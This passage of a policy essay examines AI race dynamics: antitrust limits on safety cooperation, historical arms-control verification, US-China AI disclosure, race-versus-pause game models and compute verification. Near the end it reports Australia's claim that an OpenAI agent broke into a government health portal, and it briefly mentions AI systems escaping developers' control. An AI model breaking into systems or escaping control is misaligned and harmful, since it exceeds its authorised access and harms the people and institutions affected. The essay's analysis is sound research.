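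Mandatory public disclosure may give developers a lawful way to pace their work. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models respond to each other without a contract, which antitrust law generally allows if they decide independently. But each firm must also expect its rival to respond, and companies that create that expectation through public statements can appear to be making an agreement.

In a lawsuit filed in California on September 18, 2026, four subscribers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) of illegally agreeing to slow down (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Their main evidence is that the other companies' leaders publicly endorsed Dario Amodei's essay on the day he published it. The plaintiffs want to represent paying users nationwide. In November a judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself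 from the case (Mathur-Ashton, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, 2026). That procedural ruling does not decide whether an agreement existed.

### Exemptions and guidance

Companies had official guidelines on working with competitors until December 2024, when the outgoing Biden administration withdrew them, claiming that they no longer provided "reliable guidance", according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission asked for views on a replacement on February 23, 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market group, urged them to address AI safety specifically. The International Center for Law & Economics recommended in its submission a 25 percent market-share threshold for research collaborations, as AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports.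 If the agencies protected only collaborations below that threshold, a pact among the leading developers would probably not qualify, because their combined share is likely to be higher.

Amodei's September essay asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

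Officials were unenthusiastic about an antitrust exemption. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He thought they wanted to keep challengers out. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered a meeting to any developer with a concern. In October the department was still considering new guidance, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. In November a survey of antitrust experts by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, found little support for an exemption, but many of the experts wanted guidance (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026).

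#### Collusion and blocked cooperation

Critics of an antitrust exemption fear that safety talks would become a cover for restricting competition. AI Central notes that a company that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over when a rival can release its model. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, a smaller developer, objected to rules written by a few companies "behind an antitrust waiver". His company competes with those he criticized, but an expert in the Chamber's survey also said that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. The Danish concrete sellers described earlier kept prices high without talks once they could see one another's discounts.

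Supporters of clearer rules fear that antitrust law already deters useful cooperation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information about attempts to copy their models using the models' outputs, but were unsure how much they could lawfully share, according to the International Center for Law & Economics. The existing ways to get legal certainty do not suit AI well. Just Security notes that official reviews of a proposed collaboration often take months. A federal law reduces antitrust risk for registered research ventures, but it generally does not help either, because companies must notify the government of a formal arrangement and much safety work is informal.

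Developers' statements are weak evidence of how much antitrust law deters them from cooperating, because a company that does not want to slow down can blame the law. OpenAI's chief lobbyist said in September that his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. Cooperation on some subjects is clearly possible under present law.

Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides are discussing different kinds of cooperation. In 2014 the agencies said that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks, and a similar statement could cover dangerous flaws in AI models. Mondaq cautions that the 2014 statement does not necessarily extend to the pace of development, capabilities or release dates. Officials can therefore be right that safety cooperation needs no exemption, while a company's lawyers still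 advise against an agreement on the pace of development.

Felstead favors clearer guidance and a narrow mechanism for safety cooperation, with conditions that keep it from covering ordinary collusion. He considers a law requiring developers to stop at specified capability levels the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

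## Disclosure between rival states: the historical record

Two governments can agree to slow down without violating antitrust law, but no court will punish a government that breaks the agreement. Rival states therefore depend on what they can find out about each other. During past weapons programs, states sometimes learned the truth about an adversary, sometimes believed something false and sometimes knew almost nothing, and historians can often trace what they did next.

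### Building against an imagined lead

The United States built the atomic bomb partly because it feared that Germany would build one first, though it did not know how far the Germans had got. Spending on the project reached 0.4 percent of American GDP by 1944, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. They also describe one of the few clear conflicts between speed and safety in this history. The physicist Edward Teller feared the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and although his team calculated that this was improbable, they remained worried until after the first test in July 1945. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt in 1939 to support the research, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail.

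In November 1944, before the bomb was ready, an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near having a weapon. At least one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left the American project as a result. Fear of a German bomb had started the project, but work continued after that fear was removed. The United States had already spent heavily and was still at war with Japan.

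American estimates of Soviet strength in the 1950s were also far too high. In the middle of the decade, US intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred long-range bombers within a few years. American U-2 spy planes began photographing Soviet airfields in 1956 and found far fewer. The missile gap was a similar error. By 1957 the US Air Force privately thought the Soviet Union might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, but the Soviet Union had only four in 1961. Spy satellites, which began returning film in August 1960, provided much of the evidence that corrected the estimate.

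The United States added most of its more than 1,000 missiles after it had corrected its estimates of Soviet missiles. It had already ordered some of them, and President Kennedy had campaigned on closing the missile gap. Accurate information may still have limited the total, since some Air Force commanders wanted several thousand. But false estimates cannot by themselves explain a build-up that continued for years after the government knew they were false.

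Publicizing the truth also carried a risk. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defense secretary, announced that American nuclear forces were much stronger than Soviet ones. His speech exposed Khrushchev's bluff, and some historians think this was one of Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba the next year. In the one-shot race models, a follower that sees a wide gap has less reason to take risks, but Khrushchev took a dangerous step to close the gap.

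### What Sputnik revealed

The Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, and anyone could verify the achievement. A rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could be adapted to carry a warhead to another continent. The launch showed that the Soviet Union could build such a rocket, but not how many it had. It also made Khrushchev's boast that month about mass-producing missiles easier to believe. A true report about a rival's best technology can therefore lead to a false estimate of its overall strength. An AI developer's published test results have a similar limit, since they show what its best model can do but not how many copies it can run.

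### Why states refuse inspection

Rival states seldom let each other inspect their weapons, although ignorance does so much harm that both sides would seem to gain from inspections. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is because inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. Someone who checks a military base for banned weapons also learns how to attack it. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman consider this incomplete, because a state can prove that it is complying by giving inspectors enough access.

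In their model, one state can try to arm in secret and the other tries to detect it. Suppose an attempt costs the first state 1 unit and has a 10 percent chance of success, and success is worth 50 units more than being caught and punished. The expected gain from trying is 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4 units. Suppose also that the state would lose 10 units if the deal collapsed. The deal collapses if the attempt succeeds, because the new weapons then become known, or if it fails and the other side detects it. If d is the chance of detection, the expected loss is

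10 × (0.1 + 0.9d).

If future payoffs are not discounted, the state complies when d is at least one-third. If success is worth 80 units, d must be at least two-thirds. A rival must therefore watch a state more closely when that state could gain more by cheating. These numbers are illustrative but follow the paper's formula.

Too much inspection can also undermine an agreement. The more inspectors see, the more their state gains from attacking or from building weapons designed to exploit what it has learned. Beyond some point, it would rather do so than keep the agreement. A deal is therefore possible only if inspectors can verify compliance with no more access than the inspected state can safely allow. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

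The conflict between inspection and secrecy is worst for weapons that are small, quick to make or hard to distinguish from civilian goods, because checking them requires more access. It is also worse if a state keeps other secrets in the same places. A ban on producing material for nuclear bombs is easier to check than a ban on turning existing material into bombs. Production needs a few large plants, whereas weapons work could take place at many military bases and look like ordinary explosives testing.

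#### Iraq's palaces

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors until the American invasion in 2003. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq did this to protect Saddam Hussein. Inspectors wanted access to his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to the security office that had concealed the programs. That office also guarded Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people plotting a coup. American officials took Iraq's refusals as evidence that it still had weapons.

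Coe and Vaynman conclude that the United States and Iraq could have avoided war if inspection had not endangered Saddam's regime. The evidence supports their account of Iraq's fear of inspection better than it supports this conclusion. The United States wanted to remove Saddam as well as his weapons, so proof of disarmament might not have satisfied it. Iraq had also hidden most of its biological program for years and planned to resume its weapons work once sanctions ended.

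#### Warships, armies and aircraft

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States and Britain each accepted a limit of 525,000 tons of battleships and similar vessels. Japan accepted 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The treaty had no inspectors, but large warships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could report on them. Small excesses in tonnage could escape notice, but the British navy considered them unimportant. The limits, along with a later treaty signed in London, held back this part of the naval race until the mid-1930s.

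The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces. Factories could switch from civilian to military aircraft, and countries with conscription could expand their armies quickly. Checking such limits would have required inspectors, and Britain feared they would discover how little ammunition and equipment it had. France might then have stopped believing Britain's 1925 promise to defend it against a German attack. The United States also worried that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about its defenses in the Philippines.

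#### Satellites and a sensor at the factory gate

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of missiles and bombers on both sides, with inspectors to verify the freeze. The Soviet Union rejected inspection, and American officials privately doubted that they could accept it either. The SALT I agreement of 1972 limited missile launchers instead, because satellites could count silos and submarines but not the missiles themselves. Coe and Vaynman attribute the different outcomes to better satellites.

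That is probably only part of the explanation. American satellites had already helped correct the missile estimates by 1961. A freeze in 1964 would also have preserved a large American lead, which had disappeared by 1972. SALT I did not limit how many warheads each missile carried, and both countries kept adding more. The naval powers had likewise spent less on large warships but kept building other weapons. An agreement may push competition toward capabilities that it leaves out because rivals cannot count them.

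The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 required inspectors because the missiles it covered traveled on mobile launchers that satellites could miss. In the first talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States asked for inspections at any time and place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realized they could not safely accept such inspections at their own factories.

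American engineers then designed a narrower check for one Soviet factory. A sensor at the exit could identify missiles of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles made there. The two types had identical first stages, so the sensor only had to measure the second. Both sides knew that some violations might go undetected but considered the risk acceptably small. They destroyed 2,692 missiles under the treaty.

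This is the strongest case for Coe and Vaynman's theory, because both sides argued explicitly about the balance between detecting cheating and protecting secrets. But the Soviet leadership also changed, and Mikhail Gorbachev's government decided that its generals had opposed inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. A government that wants an agreement may find the risks of inspection easier to accept, so its judgment that inspection is safe could result from wanting a deal as well as lead to one.

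Other scholars put more weight on such political motives. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger, 2024) argues that researchers should ask why adversaries negotiate at all before asking how to enforce an agreement. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) describes Cold War arms control as a way for the superpowers to prevent war by containing challenges to their joint dominance. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) studies the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses and finds that the Nixon administration pursued several aims. States can use negotiations to reduce weapons, to make war less likely or to gain an advantage. Coe and Vaynman accept that such attitudes matter, but argue that even a state seeking superiority should want to achieve it cheaply. Their theory explains which limits states can accept more convincingly than it explains when states will want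 limits.

They also suggest that a third party could avoid the conflict between proof and safety by inspecting everything and reporting only whether the state had complied. Both sides would have to trust the third party to report violations and keep everything else secret, and the CIA's use of inspection teams in Iraq shows why a state might not trust it.

### A secret program under a treaty

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a class of weapons but included no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a large secret program, partly in closed cities that did not appear on most maps. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people, though Emery-Xu and colleagues put the toll at over 100. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992.

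President Nixon had publicly ended the American offensive biological weapons program in 1969, so the Soviet Union was racing against a rival that had stopped. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Soviet biologists said that the possibility that the United States would catch up encouraged them to favor progress over safety. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet program who later defected, wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement. The announcement was true, but it did not reassure them because they could not check it.

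The treaty may even have made matters worse by giving other countries a reason to relax. The size of this effect is hard to judge because the United States had given up the weapons before the treaty existed. Even after learning how large the Soviet program had been, the United States opposed routine inspections during the 1990s, mainly to protect its research on biological defense. Both countries had reasons to keep their laboratories closed, even the one that had stopped developing such weapons.

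### When publicity about a violation backfires

A government that discovers cheating may not want others to know. Carnegie and Carson (2018), in *The Spotlight’s Harsh Glare*, identify two ways that exposing a violation can lead to more violations. A neighboring state may feel threatened and arm itself. States that face no direct threat may also conclude that cheating is more common, and less damaging to a country's reputation, than they had thought.

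Their model has a violator, a state that might copy it, and an enforcer that knows more than the others and wants both to follow the rules. The enforcer should publicize the violation if exposure and pressure would make the violator give way, or if nobody else is likely to react. But if the violator will continue regardless, and publicity would cause another state to break the rules, the enforcer does better to hide what it knows.

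Carnegie and Carson tested this using declassified American records on 13 nuclear programs, with the United States as the enforcer.

| Risk that others would follow | Violator likely to give way | Violator unlikely to give way |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Publicized: Algeria, Libya | Publicized: Argentina, Brazil |
| High | Publicized: Iraq after 1990, North Korea, South Korea, Taiwan | Hidden: India, Iraq before 1990, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa |

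By 1969 the United States had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon and would not give it up. American officials worried that Egypt and Syria would seek Soviet nuclear protection and that other countries would be less willing to sign the new Non-Proliferation Treaty. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". In September 1969 Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, agreed to keep the program quiet. The New York Times reported on it the next year, but American officials had expected leaks and hoped that enough doubt would remain.

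All 13 decisions fit the model, though Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that other reasons could also explain why the United States kept quiet about Pakistan. The records they cite show that American leaders feared publicity would lead other states to build nuclear weapons, but not that it would have done so.

These findings also complicate two cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues use to illustrate their race model. South Africa's hidden program may have avoided alarming others partly because the United States concealed what it knew. Argentina and Brazil, which the same paper presents as states that chose not to race, both had secret nuclear programs. Talks that began in 1967 helped reassure each country about the other's intentions. American publicity and pressure did not make Brazil comply, but they angered both countries enough to bring them closer. Direct contact seems to have calmed the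 two rivals more than public exposure did, although they were never bitter enemies.

If states know that an enforcer sometimes hides violations, its silence no longer reassures them. Carnegie and Carson suggest that an international body with less discretion over what it reveals could reduce this problem. Public accusations remain common in international politics (Morse and Pratt 2025, *Smoke and Mirrors*), so concealment is far from a general rule.

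AI companies could react to one another's violations in similar ways. OpenAI's marginal-risk clause already makes the company's safeguards depend partly on a rival's lapses. A regulator that receives confidential reports of such a lapse might prefer to have it corrected privately before publicizing it. If the company refused to change, the regulator would have to choose, as the United States did with Israel, between publicizing the violation and keeping it secret. Rivals that suspected the regulator of hiding violations would have less reason to trust it.

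### The agreements that never happened

Treaties are a biased sample of attempts at arms control, because states mostly sign them when they can already check compliance or when inspection seems safe. Governments limited battleships, which spies could count, but not aircraft. They limited missile launchers once both sides were content to rely on satellites. Rivals could usually observe compliance with the treaties that worked, but that does not mean greater transparency would produce similar success elsewhere. The same features that made these weapons easy to observe also made them easier to limit. Battleships, for example, took years to build, so a state had time to respond to cheating.

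The biological weapons treaty is an exception because it had no reliable way to check compliance. It failed to stop the Soviet program, which is consistent with the view that verification matters, but one case is not enough to establish how well inspections would have worked.

The record is also biased in the other direction, and may exaggerate how often secrecy leads to a build-up. Historians can study the missile gap because the mistake became public and governments later released their files. A secret program that never alarmed a rival, or that its owner abandoned, leaves less evidence and attracts less attention.

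The best way to separate the effects of transparency from those of the agreements that accompany it is to look at weapons that rivals could see but had not agreed to limit. Before 1914, Britain and Germany could count each other's battleships about as easily as the naval powers could in 1922. But they had no treaty limiting the number, and each used what it learned about the other's construction to justify building more.

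## The United States and China: what AI disclosure gives away and what could be checked

American and Chinese AI developers can watch each other closely, and no treaty limits what either side builds. Critics of the American disclosure laws worry that China benefits more than the United States, because Chinese developers not covered by the laws can still read what American developers publish. How much China gains depends on what the documents contain and how much of that it could already learn in other ways.

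| Information | What a foreign state could gain | Another way to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Ideas for safeguards; a rough picture of what the developer tests | Frameworks that developers published before any law required them |
| Test results for a released model | An estimate of how far behind it is | Using the model |
| Test results for an unreleased model | Early warning of an advance, and proof that it is possible | Leaks and spying |
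| Training method | A shortcut to a similar model | Research papers, open models, theft, hiring, training on another model's answers |
| Security weakness | A way to steal or misuse the model | Probing the developer's systems |

The first two rows cover most of what the state laws make public. A safety framework does little to help a rival catch up, and the developer that wrote it may even benefit if the rival copies it. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), both sides gained from preventing accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

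That reasoning doesn't hold for all safety information. Bucknall and colleagues point out that some safety techniques, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, also improve its performance. Tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon can reveal sensitive facts about the weapons. The state laws let developers redact such details.

Disclosing security weaknesses could do the most damage. New York requires a developer's framework to describe how it protects unreleased models, and a list of unfixed flaws would be valuable to a spy. Developers may redact these details too, so the confidential reports may be the greater danger. Anyone who broke into the state office that keeps them could read about several leading developers at once. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had taken records on more than 21 million people from its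 personnel office, and American officials blamed China.

China has had much better sources on training methods than American safety documents. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries. Microsoft opened a research lab in Beijing in 1998, and its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. Knowledge also flowed the other way. In 2015, a team at that lab introduced a network design that greatly advanced AI worldwide.

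Some transfers are illegal or break a company's terms of use. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI computing systems to benefit China. A developer can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese competitors, including DeepSeek, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. A safety framework contains nothing nearly as useful for copying a model as those exchanges. The training disclosures in Beyer's federal bill could give away more than a framework does.

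### How the United States reacted to DeepSeek

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best public model on several tests. It published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, and a paper on how R1 was trained. A month earlier, DeepSeek had said the final training run for the underlying model cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and the purchase of chips.

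A week after R1's release, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent in a day, and President Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry. Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", one of the few public statements in which a leading developer said it would hurry because of a rival. But OpenAI had already promised its next model, o3-mini, within weeks, so it's unclear how much the company sped up.

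Changes in spending are harder to attribute to DeepSeek. Microsoft had announced an $80 billion data-center plan before R1 came out, and Meta announced plans to spend up to $65 billion three days before Nvidia's shares fell. Amazon and Google announced large increases in February, but American companies were already expanding quickly.

Several American agencies and states barred DeepSeek from official devices. In April 2025 the US government required a license for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, but it allowed sales again that summer. In December Trump agreed to sales of the more powerful H200. DeepSeek's release strengthened talk of a race, but it is less clear that it produced a lasting change in policy.

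### How both governments reacted to Mythos

Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release because of its skill at breaking into computer systems. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that alarm about the model in Washington and Beijing prompted quiet discussions in the spring of 2026 about an emergency channel, before Trump visited Beijing in May.

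Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that he had urged Trump's incoming team to continue talks with China on AI. He said the team had shown little interest, but that this changed in the weeks after Mythos appeared. Aalok Mehta, a policy researcher, said in the same article that American policymakers gave almost no support to formal talks with China on AI governance. Their alarm made them willing to open a channel but not to negotiate limits.

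Chinese state media and other Chinese commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage, according to Asia Times (2026). They pointed to the AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries in July, and they expected more American controls.

Americans learned from DeepSeek's release mainly that a rival had almost caught up, while both governments learned from Mythos that AI had become dangerous to them. The different reactions fit the models discussed earlier, in which learning that a rival is close encourages haste and learning of a shared danger can encourage restraint. Two cases can't establish the pattern, especially since the political setting had also changed. Neither company was obeying a disclosure law, and DeepSeek revealed far more about its methods than any current American law requires.

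### What China's rules reveal

China requires AI developers to disclose much more to the government than to the public. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI services to the public in China have had to complete a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, if those services can influence public opinion. The regulator publishes lists of approved services but not the full assessments.

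These assessments focus on different dangers than the American frameworks do. A 2024 technical standard calls for at least 2,000 test questions on subjects such as political content, discrimination and privacy. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company uses internally or does not offer to the public in China, whereas California requires regular reports on the risks of internal use.

Another Chinese rule, in force since 2021, requires technology companies to report security flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that this rule had helped Chinese state hackers exploit flaws before anyone had fixed them. A state could therefore use a safety reporting system to gain an advantage over a rival. Chinese officials could suspect that an American agency would use AI incident reports in the same way.

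An American developer cannot learn from China's public lists whether a Chinese rival has slowed down or how it handles catastrophic risks. It learns more from the models themselves, because DeepSeek and several other Chinese companies publish their weights and describe how they build their models. These companies disclose much less about how they decide whether a model is safe.

### The arguments for and against racing

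*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out four assumptions behind the argument that the United States should race, then criticizes the argument. The first is that developers can soon build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as the best humans at every kind of mental work. The second is that whoever controls AGI will be able to dominate everyone else. The third is that national security depends on who gets there first, and the fourth is that a rival is racing or soon will be.

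Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this view with a game. If both states hold back, each gets 3 points, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other does, each state does better by racing, although both would prefer that both hold back than that both race.

Supporters of racing can accept that AI is dangerous and still reach this conclusion. Safety researchers may need advanced models to study, so slowing AI development might also slow safety research. If China ignored a pause, it could end up with the more dangerous systems. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a related argument in November 2026, when he called the American lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

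Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the game leaves out much of the danger. Developers might lose control of their systems, and a state that expected its rival to gain total dominance might attack first. If these dangers cut the value of a mutual race from 2 points to −1, a state facing a racing rival would do better to hold back and score 0. They also doubt that winning would bring complete domination. They concede that racing may be justified against a rival that is certain to race, but think a state can influence what its rival does.

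The disagreement therefore depends partly on China's intentions. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Critics of a pause point to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive has announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion in investment. One company's plan does not prove what its government intends, but a government could hardly ignore it. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

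### When a state would pause out of self-interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that a moratorium could survive even if neither state acts generously. In its model, two states each choose to race toward superintelligence or pause. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and each state loses C in a catastrophe. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. C has no upper limit, whereas in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model a team never loses more from a disaster than from a bitter enemy's victory.

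A simplified calculation shows how this changes the race. Suppose that losing is worth nothing (W = 1), only the winner can cause a catastrophe, and two evenly matched states each have a 50 percent chance of winning if both race or both pause. If only one races, it wins 90 percent of the time. Racing against a paused rival is worth 0.9 × (0.85 − 0.15C), while pausing as well is worth 0.5, so pausing is better once C exceeds about 2.

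If the rival is already racing, pausing alone is worthwhile only if C exceeds about 22, because it cuts the chance of catastrophe only from 15 to 13.5 percent and gives up most of the chance of winning. When C is between 2 and 22, both states pausing and both states racing are stable outcomes. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Trust", because each state wants to pause only if it believes the other will. Verification would help most when C is in this range.

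#### The gap between leader and laggard

A large lead changes both states' choices. Suppose the leader wins 95 percent of the time if both make the same choice, and 80 percent of the time if it pauses while the laggard races. The leader's pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15 to 3 percent, so it gains by pausing even if C is only 0.1. Racing against a paused leader raises the laggard's chance of winning from 5 to 20 percent, so the laggard pauses only if C exceeds 4. Roussel and colleagues call the result "Subversion". A state that is far ahead can gain by pausing alone, but its pause may not persuade the laggard to pause too.

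Disclosure could push states toward either racing or pausing. Roussel and colleagues find that states are more likely to race when they are confident that superintelligence is possible, so impressive test results could encourage racing. Reports of AI systems escaping control could encourage pausing by making C seem larger. The Mythos announcement may have had both effects.

The paper, which has not yet been peer reviewed, claims that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people see more danger in AI. Much of its evidence comes from open letters and American opinion polls, which are weak evidence of how Chinese leaders judge the risk. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In the paper's model, a pause removes all the danger, but a real one might only postpone it.

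#### Sharing technology in return for restraint

The leader could make restraint more attractive by promising the loser a share of the benefits, as with a windfall clause between companies. In the example with level states, if losing were worth half as much as winning, each state would join a pause once C exceeded about 0.5 instead of 2. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar bargain, in which states without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and accepted inspections in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology.

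Sharing medical discoveries or supervised access to a model would make losing the race less damaging without helping the laggard build its own model. Sharing training methods would help the laggard catch up, and states are most tempted to race when they are nearly level. Any such bargain also faces political resistance, since Trump has made clear that he does not want to share the American lead with China.

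### What each side could check

Training a leading model takes a lot of equipment. A run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 32,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days, at the speed per chip assumed earlier. The chips and their cooling would draw about 45 megawatts, enough for more than 30,000 American homes. A developer that stretched the run over a year would need only about 8,000 chips and 11 megawatts, which would be easier to hide.

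| What to check | How | How mature the method is | What it would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers | Satellite images, heat and power use | In use today | Location and approximate size |
| Chips | Sales records, inspections and location checks | Records exist; location checks are at an early stage | A country's computing power and where it keeps its chips |
| Training runs | Inspectors re-run parts of a recorded run | Research proposals and small tests | Code, data and possibly the model itself |
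| Model capabilities and safeguards | Outside evaluators test the model | In use within companies, with no shared standard between states | Unreleased capabilities and weaknesses |

Satellite monitoring is the least intrusive way to check, but it cannot show whether a data center is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Chips are easier to count than algorithms, but the count shows only how much computing a state could do. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that measurements of its capabilities are imprecise.

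A location check times a chip's reply to a trusted server. A signal travels about 200 kilometers through optical fiber in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometers of the server. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built software of this kind for customers to use voluntarily.

Such a check could help catch smugglers, but China may see it as a tool for spying or sabotage. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether H20 chips contained tracking or shutdown features. Checks built into American chips also won't cover chips that China makes itself. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s as they try to develop their own chips.

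Training runs are harder to verify. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips regularly save a digital fingerprint of the model they are training. Inspectors would later examine a sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce training records that matched the fingerprints. The inspectors could then re-run short segments to check that the records were genuine. Re-running 1 percent of a $140 million training run would cost about $1.4 million.

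This method works only if inspectors know where the chips are, because a hidden data center would give them no records to check. Inspectors would also have access to valuable secrets unless they worked inside a secure facility that let out only the result. The nuclear powers faced the same conflict between proof and secrecy, but software is much easier to copy than a missile.

Rivals could develop these checks together before agreeing on any limits. Bucknall and colleagues consider verification and shared safety protocols well suited to joint research. They cite the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists collaborated on ways to verify nuclear agreements. The Open Skies Treaty is another precedent. It let members fly over one another's territory, but only with agreed sensors of limited resolution, and the country being observed could inspect the aircraft first.

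### The US-China dialogue

The two governments' first formal talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, went badly. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to American export controls. Sullivan said Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal for limits as "a trap". Even so, in November 2024 the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

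Talks resumed through trade officials. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). China's commerce ministry says the first dialogue took place during trade negotiations in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that their statements differ in wording. The American one refers to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with another exchange "by" November, while the Chinese one uses "AI" instead of "Super Intelligence" and "in" instead of "by". Neither statement commits either side to slowing development or admitting inspectors.

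On November 10 Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). That would let each country compare safety practices without revealing how it builds its models. Six days later the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents in overseas data centers. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

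Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting contains this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Inspectors could not easily tell whether an officer had made a decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation. Press accounts of the meeting do not mention a separate session of the dialogue or a working incident channel.

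#### Making an incident channel work

A channel for reporting AI incidents could stop the United States or China from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. AI agents have already crossed borders, and Australia says an OpenAI agent broke into a government health portal. If a Chinese agent accidentally shut down an American hospital, Beijing could promptly explain what happened, but Washington would still need some reason to believe the explanation.

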